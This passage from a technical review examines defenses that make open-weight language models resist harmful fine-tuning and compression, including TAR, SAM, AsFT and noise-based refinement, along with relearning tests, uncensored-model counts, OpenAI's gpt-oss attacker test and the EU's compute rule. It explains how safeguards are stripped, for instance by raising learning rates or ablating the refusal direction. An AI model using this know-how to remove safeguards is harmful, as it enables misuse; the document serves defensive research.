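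To choose $S$, they train a simple classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe answers using the model's final activations. They then keep the 1% of weight vectors whose direction most resembles the classifier's. In their measurements, fewer than 0.5% of these vectors accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss, which gives some support for choosing so few.

The most informative experiment compares four training runs of LLaMA-3-8B that use the same preference data and differ only in which weights SAM perturbs. Each run uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Two automatic judges, MD-Judge and a safety model from Nvidia, decide whether each answer is harmful.

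| Weights that SAM perturbs | Requests like those in training: MD-Judge | Nvidia judge | Four other benchmarks: MD-Judge | Nvidia judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-related 1% | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The selected weights beat the full set by 0.5 and 1.0 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks but did worse on familiar requests. Differences this small could easily change with another training run, so they are at most weak evidence for selection.

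The paper's headline results show much lower attack success rates, about 1% to 3% for the same model, but SAM is not the main reason. Those figures match versions built on Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO that allows for mislabeled examples, and Dr.DPO alone had already lowered the rate on familiar requests to 4.4%. The method also lowered the largest measured curvature, from 9.5 with Dr.DPO to 6.2, but this is weak evidence of durability because a model that refuses with near certainty has low curvature anyway. The main experiments changed the test prompts and added wrong labels to the training data. They show that the models handle new requests well, but they did not include fine-tuning the protected models afterward, so whether a customer's training would undo this remains open.

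### Two methods that work at a different stage

AsFT (anchoring safety in fine-tuning) acts during the customer's training instead of before release. Yang and colleagues, whose plot of the narrow safety basin motivated it, add a penalty to the task loss:

$$\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|\Delta W_\perp\|^2$$

AsFT penalizes $\Delta W_\perp$, the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, which is the difference in weights between the aligned model and its unaligned version. In tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful. Averaged over the different shares of harmful examples, unsafe answers made up 21.5% of the total with ordinary fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. Task accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT and 83.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

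Almost every direction in weight space is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so this penalty may act largely as a general limit on how far the weights move. Comparing it with a plain limit of the same strength would show how much the alignment direction contributes. AsFT works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it, so it suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service but doesn't protect against someone who downloads the weights.

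Zeroth-order refinement, which *Aligned but Fragile* proposes, adds a few extra steps at the end of ordinary safety training. Each step measures the loss at two opposite noisy points and moves along the line between them:

$$g = \frac{\ell(\theta + \beta v) - \ell(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

where $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is a small distance. On average this follows the slope of the noise-averaged loss, the same quantity that the Gaussian optimizer lowers. The method needs no gradient calculation and so uses about a third of the memory. It perturbs only the layers whose disturbance hurts safety most.

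| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attack success on HarmBench | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the safety improvement. In this comparison, the refinement's largest gain was 2.3 points, or seven answers in 300, with 4-bit weights and activations. A fairer comparison gave one model ten refinement steps and another model ten extra steps of ordinary training. The refined model had the lower average attack success rate under every kind of disturbance. The refinement added two and a half minutes to a 19-minute run, so a developer who expects customers to compress a model can try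 it with little extra training time. The tests covered rounding and noise but did not cover further fine-tuning.

### Claimed and measured recovery times

Developers of some defenses, including TAR, have reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defenses using models that other researchers had published. They trained each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, six per step, until it answered more than 60% of the 255 held-out questions correctly or reached 510 steps. They repeated this with three random seeds at each of five learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

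| Defense | Steps at learning rate 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | over 510 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | over 510 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | over 510 | 66 | 66 |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers the model's activations away from their usual values on dangerous topics. GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text.

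Nearly every defense looks strong in the first column. TAR, for example, had reached only 31% accuracy after 510 steps. Raising the learning rate tenfold brought the knowledge back within 70 steps for every defense in the table. TAR took 66 steps, which use about 400 questions. Of the ten models, only the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which has a different architecture, lasted longer than 70 steps.

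SAM added almost nothing here. The averages of 40 and 43 steps appear to come from checks made every ten steps, so the difference means only that one run in three needed one more check. At the highest learning rate, the SAM version lasted longer, 63 steps against 46, but the figure for plain NPO varied by 25 steps between seeds. An attacker would use whichever rate works fastest, and the two versions last about equally long when each is attacked at the rate that works fastest against it. This result is weaker than the one Fan and colleagues reported, though their attacks used far less data and a different model.

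The comparison is limited because the models did not all start at the same accuracy. The undefended one began at 48%, so it had less to learn. The paper also gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the table but Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an appendix. Neither problem could explain the difference between 66 steps and thousands. The ten defenses do not include latent adversarial training.

A developer's claim that a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning can be accurate but misleading if the developer tested only a low learning rate. In a second test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned two defended models on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails and counted the steps until more than 60% of the answers were harmful. One model was defended with TAR and the other with RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful text into noise. At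 the lowest learning rate, neither model crossed the threshold in 2,597 steps, although TAR came close, at 58%. At the highest rate, TAR crossed it after 46 steps and RepNoise after 63, compared with 40 for an undefended Llama model.

The relevant time depends on who is training the model. Rosati and colleagues take their threat model partly from a review by Casper and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), in which the attacker has full access to the weights. Such an attacker chooses the learning rate, so only the shortest time in each row matters. The longer times may apply to a customer who trains at a low learning rate on harmless data, but the table doesn't include tests on harmless data. Rosati and colleagues also shuffled the training data differently for each seed, a precaution from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which had warned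 that developers test the durability of safeguards too narrowly.

### Does a flat loss slow an attacker?

Fan and colleagues argue that relearning fails when the loss around the unlearned model is flat, because small changes to the weights then make little difference. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss is unlikely to stop an attacker, because it allows larger training steps. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they concern different attackers.

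Suppose an attacker wants to move one weight from 0 to 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c(w-1)^2$ and curvature $c$. Each step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \alpha c$. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a single step reaches the goal. If the defender flattens the loss to $c = 0.01$ and the attacker keeps $\alpha = 1$, halving the distance takes 69 steps. But steps are stable as long as $\alpha$ is less than $2/c$, so the attacker can raise $\alpha$ to 100 and again reach the goal in one step.

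Flatness gives lasting protection only if something stops the attacker from taking larger steps. A direction in which the loss is still sharp can do this, because the sharpest direction limits the step size in every direction. SpecDef relies on the same limit. A loss that is flat in every direction doesn't impose it.

Rosati and colleagues suspect that many existing defenses rely on flatness in the attacker's direction. They found no unusual stretching in the defended models' weight matrices, which rules out a SpecDef-like mechanism, and they saw the gradients of NPO, GradDiff and RepNoise shrink during the runs that failed to recover the knowledge. They then rewrote the models to raise the curvature without changing any output. NPO and its SAM version, which had both resisted recovery for 510 steps, recovered the knowledge in 73 and 70 steps. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove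 it. The same rewriting also cut the undefended model's recovery time from 100 steps to 20, so it may simply work like a higher learning rate.

Flatness is useful when the person changing the model cannot freely choose the size of the change. Rounding has a fixed size, for example, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers can set the learning rate itself. The results of Fan and colleagues suggest that flatness also helps somewhat against an attacker with very few examples, but it is a poor defense against someone who has enough data and can try five learning rates.

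### The cost to correction and useful adaptation

A training method that makes a model resist change does not distinguish improvements from harmful changes. Suppose a developer has mistakenly trained a model to refuse nurses who ask about safe drug doses. The safety loss counts those refusals as correct. SAM will then lower the loss at neighboring models too, making them more likely to refuse the nurses and the mistake harder to undo. A developer who is unsure of the model's values, as Anthropic says it is, therefore has a reason to worry about making those values too hard to change.

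The methods differ in how much they impair adaptation. SpecDef blocks harmless training as well as harmful training, and its inventors call this a limitation that later work might remove by tying the effect to particular data. In *TamperBench*, TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exam score by more than half before any attack. By contrast, the small model that Chen and colleagues trained under noise learned Alpaca almost as fast as the ordinary one. They present this as evidence that sturdier models can still learn, which would help customers but also attackers who want to teach a model something new. Training under noise may preserve refusals that harmless fine-tuning would otherwise erode, but this result gives no reason to expect it to slow the learning of a harmful skill.

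TAR's objective could in principle treat harmful and harmless training differently, because the developer decides which attacks to simulate. A second term could reward the model for adapting quickly to harmless tasks. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that weight updates from training on math and on harmful answers had more in common with each other than either had with the alignment update, so a method that slows harmful training may well slow harmless training too.

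A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping an unprotected copy. SpecDef, TAR and zeroth-order refinement all apply to a finished model, so the developer can correct the private copy, protect it again and release the new version. But people who have already downloaded the old version keep its faults, which the protection makes harder for them to repair. The problem mainly affects open-weight models, whose users value the freedom to adapt them. For most of the defenses that Rosati and colleagues tested, the problem is probably minor, because a delay of a few dozen steps is too short to obstruct a correction or stop an attack.

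## How far real modifications move a model, and the radius each threat requires

Whether a defense is strong enough depends on the changes people actually make to a model. Common changes differ in size by factors of thousands, and the largest are often not the most harmful.

### Sizes of common changes

The first row below is an estimate. The other figures come from Chen and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025).

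| Change | Size |
|---|---|
| Rounding 7.6 billion weights to 4 bits | length about 170 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | length 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench with compliant answers | length 0.071 |
| 16 steps of full fine-tuning, 0.5 billion weights | 0.00013 |
| 16 steps of LoRA, same model | 0.000000095 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 85% to 94% of weights changed |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 4% to 31.5% of weights changed |

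The estimate for rounding assumes that all the weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and that the 16 permitted values are evenly spaced, which puts them 0.0067 apart. The typical error is then $0.0067/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.0019$ per weight, and the total length is about $0.0019 \times \sqrt{7.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 170$. Real software sets the range separately for small blocks of weights, so the true figure varies, but it would have to be 50 times smaller to match the Alpaca run. Rounding is therefore probably the longest move in the table. Yet in *Aligned but Fragile* rounding roughly doubled one model's attack success rate and barely affected another's, while five training steps on ten harmful examples broke the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat.

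LoRA shows the same mismatch between distance and harm. After 16 steps, full fine-tuning had moved the small Qwen model about 1,400 times as far as LoRA had. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that LoRA can change the weights only in some directions, so its update resembles the part of the full update that lies in those directions, which is shorter than the whole. But in *TamperBench*, harmful training with LoRA produced models almost as dangerous as those from full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.82). *Log Probability Tracking* calls its figures L2 distances, which would normally mean total lengths, but they look more like averages per weight. If an optimizer moves each of 500 million weights by 0.00001, the total length is already 0.22. The ratio between the two methods is the same under either reading.

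Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 steps. Some of this may come from rounding, since a very small update can't change a weight stored with few digits. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divided the total change in all the weights by the sum of their sizes before and after training. By this measure, reinforcement learning changed both tested models much less than supervised fine-tuning did. But OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to remove nearly all of a model's refusals, so its smaller changes to the weights don't make it safer.

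Merging combines two models by averaging their weights, so the merged model's distance from the original can be calculated from the positions of its parents. If two fine-tuned models have each moved 3.14 from the same original in perpendicular directions, their average lies $3.14/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.2$ from the original, closer than either parent. If one parent had lost its safeguards, the shorter distance would not show whether the merged model had regained them.

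Rosati and colleagues consider it unpromising to defend a model by placing it far from any harmful version. A pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on most tasks, and earlier methods designed to increase the distance did not work.

### One fine-tuning run against a proved radius

The certificate for Qwen2.5-7B guarantees a smoothed safety score of 0.5 out to a distance of 0.0038. The Alpaca run went about 830 times as far. At that distance the strong bound gives

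$$\Phi\!\left(1.28 - \frac{3.14}{0.003}\right) \approx \Phi(-1{,}045)$$

which is zero for all practical purposes. Even the AdvBench run, at 0.071, went 19 times as far as the radius. Extending the guarantee to 3.14 would require noise of $3.14/1.28 \approx 2.5$ per weight, about 400 times the level that reduces the model's coding score to zero.

In its simplest form, Adam moves every weight by the learning rate at each training step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step then has a length of $0.00001 \times \sqrt{7.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.87$, which is 230 times the certified radius. A single step would stay inside the radius only if the learning rate were below about 0.00000004. The lowest rate in the recovery tests of Rosati and colleagues was more than 20 times higher. So the certificate would not cover even the first step of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

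The Alpaca run, however, moved the model by only about 0.000036 per weight, compared with the certificate's random noise of 0.003 per weight. Going by the width of the safety basin, a developer would place the fine-tuned model well inside it, but going by the certificate, the model would be far outside the guaranteed region. The developer could not tell from either comparison whether the model is safe. Qi and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama-2-7b-Chat after training it on Alpaca, and found that the training had weakened its safety.

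### What people do with released weights

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Most are presumably harmless adaptations, but some are "uncensored", meaning that someone has removed their safeguards, and two studies have counted these.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number added each month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few models account for a large share of the downloads, and even the tenth most popular had 2.6 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person or program can download a model many times. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models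 as not suitable for all audiences.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models released between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges. A language model sorted the candidates, so some may be in the wrong category. Producers released about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they released about 338 a month. Removing safeguards had therefore become much easier, although the models with safeguards were no closer in weight space to models without them.

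The copies matter for the definition of a neighborhood because they combine the removal of safeguards with compression, which lets the model run on a home computer. Different people often make the two changes, and only 24% of the producers who removed safeguards also published compressed copies. A developer who tests fine-tuning and quantization separately would not have tested these models. One producer's 192 originals had led to roughly 1,800 compressed copies under other accounts, so deleting the originals would leave nearly all of the copies available.

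10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. New applications began appearing faster in mid-2025, before the surge in new models. Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models locally, appeared in the documentation of 43% of the applications. Ease of use seems to have mattered more to this growth than the number of models available.

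### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could turn the larger one into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the assumed attacker as someone who has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This in effect defines a neighborhood of models that the attacker could reach with a stated method and budget.

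The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by training it with web browsing and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, by training it to break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

By the usual test of refusals, the neighborhood had failed completely. OpenAI's decision depended on a different condition, which limits what any reachable model can do:

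$$\max_{\theta' \in R(\theta, b)} C(\theta') < C_{\text{High}}$$

Here $C$ is dangerous capability and $C_{\text{High}}$ is OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model stayed below the threshold in both fields.

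On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below "High". On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with browsing.

This is a much better release test than counting the unmodified model's refusals, because it uses a strong, well-funded attacker and measures the harm that matters most. But as with any search, a later method might produce a more capable model from the same weights than the best one Wallace and colleagues could produce. The condition also covers only severe harm in two fields, so an uncensored gpt-oss could still write scams.

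OpenAI also weighed whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from open-weight models already available, and concluded that it would add little. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the researchers had not fine-tuned the competing models, which could therefore do more than the comparison showed. But this kind of comparison is risky as a general rule, because if every developer may exceed the last release by a small amount, the increases can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify.

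A capability limit will also stop working as models improve. When OpenAI published the gpt-oss test, it was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. An open-weight model at that level would immediately fail the condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so developers of open models have probably faced this problem since 2026.

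### The European Union's one-third rule

Regulators also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone else who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

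The European Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of new training data requires more computation on a larger model. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning falls below the limit, that a modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification, and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

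A third of a model's original training compute is far too large a safety radius. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, so a third would be about 183 billion. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of that, in their longest attempt to restore dangerous knowledge. Removing refusals takes far less training than that. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) accordingly list fine-tuning among the legal loopholes in compute-based rules.

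But the rule's purpose is to decide who must do the paperwork, and a low limit would burden every firm that adapts a model to its own documents. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The limit uses computation as a proxy for the underlying criterion, which is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Computation is a better proxy for added capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, than for removed safeguards, which take little.

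A study for the Commission's research service proposed measuring behavior directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would score the original and the modified model on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

where $C_{o,i}$ and $C_{a,i}$ are the levels of ability $i$ in the original and the altered model. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up correctly. It would still miss most uncensored models. If someone removes a model's refusals and leaves its abilities intact, $d$ is zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest measuring tendencies too, but leave the details to future work.

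Their framework also classifies a change by how it is implemented, even when the effect is the same. It says that fine-tuning modifies the underlying model and that activation steering does not. But Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction from the activations has exactly the same effect as a fixed edit to the weights. A regulator who followed the framework literally would treat these two systems differently even though they behave identically.

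The main development of 2026 was enforcement. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another Commission FAQ, published before those requests, which explains that duties may shift with the level of modification and with who has operational control. Control is a useful addition because it identifies who can test the new model.

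### Six threats

The table applies the definitions to six situations. All six use the reachable neighborhood, but they differ in which models count and whether the typical or the worst result matters.

| Threat | Who acts | Models within reach | Unit | What must be safe | Protection available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | An operator saving memory | A short list of compressed versions | Bits per number, for a named method | Every version on the list | Testing each version; zeroth-order refinement |
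| Benign customization | A customer with its own data | Results of ordinary training | Steps on a given kind of data | The typical result | Safety examples in the data; testing the result |
| Continual updating | The developer | Each version in a sequence | Change in behavior since the first version | Every version put into use | Testing each version; returning to an older one |
| Fine-tuning service | A customer picks the data and a company trains | Whatever the company's limits allow | Permitted examples, steps and learning rates | The worst result | Data checks, tests, monitoring, closing accounts |
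| Attacker with open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Whatever skill and money allow | Cost of the best known attack | The worst result | Tests before release; filtered training data; withholding the weights |
| Untrusted supplier | A supplier prepares the model and a buyer updates it | Results of the buyer's updates | The updates the buyer plans | The worst result | A known supplier; trial updates on unpredictable data |

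A worst-case guarantee over a ball in weight space would cover any of these threats if the ball were large enough, but nobody can prove a guarantee for a ball of the necessary size. Average-case noise does not model any of these threats well, though it is a reasonable model of random hardware faults and may serve as a rough first check before compression.

Compression is the easiest threat to handle because few compressed versions of a model are in common use. A developer can produce the common 4-bit and 8-bit versions, test them all and publish the ones that pass, without measuring how far each is from the original. But operators may use a method the developer didn't test.

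When a model is continually updated, the version each change is measured from matters as much as the unit of measurement. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the safety score by at most 0.02 from the previous version. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.01 would all pass, and together they could take the score from 0.99 to 0.89. If the limit applied to the total drop from the first version, the third update would exceed it. Bach and colleagues cap the total drop, limiting how far the VISAGE score may fall from its original value at any stage. They found that enforcing this cap during training took too much computation, because each check requires testing many perturbed models.

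One method measures how strongly each training example pulls on the weights and trains only on the fifth of the data whose pull is closest to the middle. After four tasks in a row, ordinary training left Qwen3-4B with an attack success rate of 16.6%, training on a random fifth left it with 11.8%, and this selection left it with 6.0%. Choosing the examples with the weakest pull reduced the rate further, to 3.0%, but lowered the average task score from 58.1 to 56.3. The method suits a developer that updates its own model, but an attacker would not use it.

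Customers of a fine-tuning service may be malicious, as may users of open weights, but the company running the service can shrink the neighborhood of models they can reach. It sets the learning rate and the number of steps, keeps the finished weights, and can refuse to serve a model that fails a test. Consistent with this division of control, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may determine who counts as the modifier in such a service.

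An untrusted supplier may have prepared the model to become unsafe after exactly the update that the buyer is likely to make. Showing that a typical update leaves the model safe is therefore not enough, even though the buyer has no harmful intent.

### Whether a single radius can serve

No single radius in weight space suits all six threats. A ball large enough to include 4-bit rounding needs a radius of 170, and it also contains the results of most fine-tuning, including harmful runs. If every model in that ball had to be safe, every open-weight model in *TamperBench* would fail. A radius of 0.0038 is small enough to allow proofs about the models inside it, but it excludes every change people actually make.

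Money is a better unit for the radius but doesn't solve the problem. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, while an honest company might spend thousands of dollars adapting a model to its trade. A radius of $1,000 would be a poor measure of the honest company's risk, because what the company gets for its money is usually very different from the worst result the same amount could buy.

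A well-funded attacker who holds the weights can also compress them or train on harmless data, so the attacker's neighborhood contains those in every other row except the untrusted supplier's. A model that stays safe against the attacker should therefore be safe in those rows too, but only if "safe" means the same thing in each, and in practice it does not. The altered gpt-oss met OpenAI's condition because its abilities were limited, even though it refused almost nothing. That result does not show that a hospital's compressed copy of gpt-oss will handle a suicidal patient well. For refusals, passing the attacker's test would in principle cover those rows, but no model in *TamperBench* passed it, so developers still need the weaker tests to compare models for ordinary use.

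A useful claim about a neighborhood therefore has to specify the actor, the method, the budget and the behavior that must persist. A developer can check a modest claim such as "safe after 4-bit rounding with a named method, on these tests" in a day, but nobody can check "robust to modification" because it is too vague.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Some argue that developers should put less effort into making weights robust and more into controlling access, monitoring use, and retesting after every change. The evidence favors this view wherever one organization controls the weights. Testing a new version takes a few hundred prompts and measures the behavior that matters. Protective training delayed most informed attackers by only a few dozen steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that would let a provider prove in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change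 a model's behavior, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

Retesting finds only what the tests look for, so it can miss misbehavior that depends on particular prompts. It also requires someone to know that the model has changed, and a business that uses a model through another company's servers may not be told of an update. As a partial remedy, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes that such customers watch for shifts in the probabilities that the service reports for its output. In one of its examples, a version of GPT-4o showed no detectable change between June and December 2025. Changes made with LoRA were much harder to detect than those made with full fine-tuning, although LoRA can remove safeguards just as well.

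Robust weights still help protect against accidental changes. Thousands of small operators compress and adapt open-weight models, and many will never run a safety test. A model that still refuses harmful requests after rounding and a few hundred steps of harmless training protects these operators' users without any effort from the operators.

Once a developer has published the weights, most outside safeguards are gone as well. The developer can't monitor private copies or recall them. Licenses may forbid misuse, but Özcan and colleagues note that they are hard to enforce. Hosting sites have some influence. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so acting against a few large repackagers would affect more models than acting against the producers, most of whom had published only one model. Hugging Face no longer lists one of the three accounts. But compression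 is easy, so other accounts could take over.

For open weights, the most important decision comes before release. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after evidence that the risks are manageable. A developer could first give access to vetted researchers, then publish the weights after a test like OpenAI's. This would delay some useful research, and it would have limited effect if a competitor published a similar model without any test. Özcan and colleagues observe that this can happen today because there is no common standard. Tiers are therefore most useful for a model well ahead of every open alternative, because withholding weights keeps a capability out of reach only if no open model already has it.
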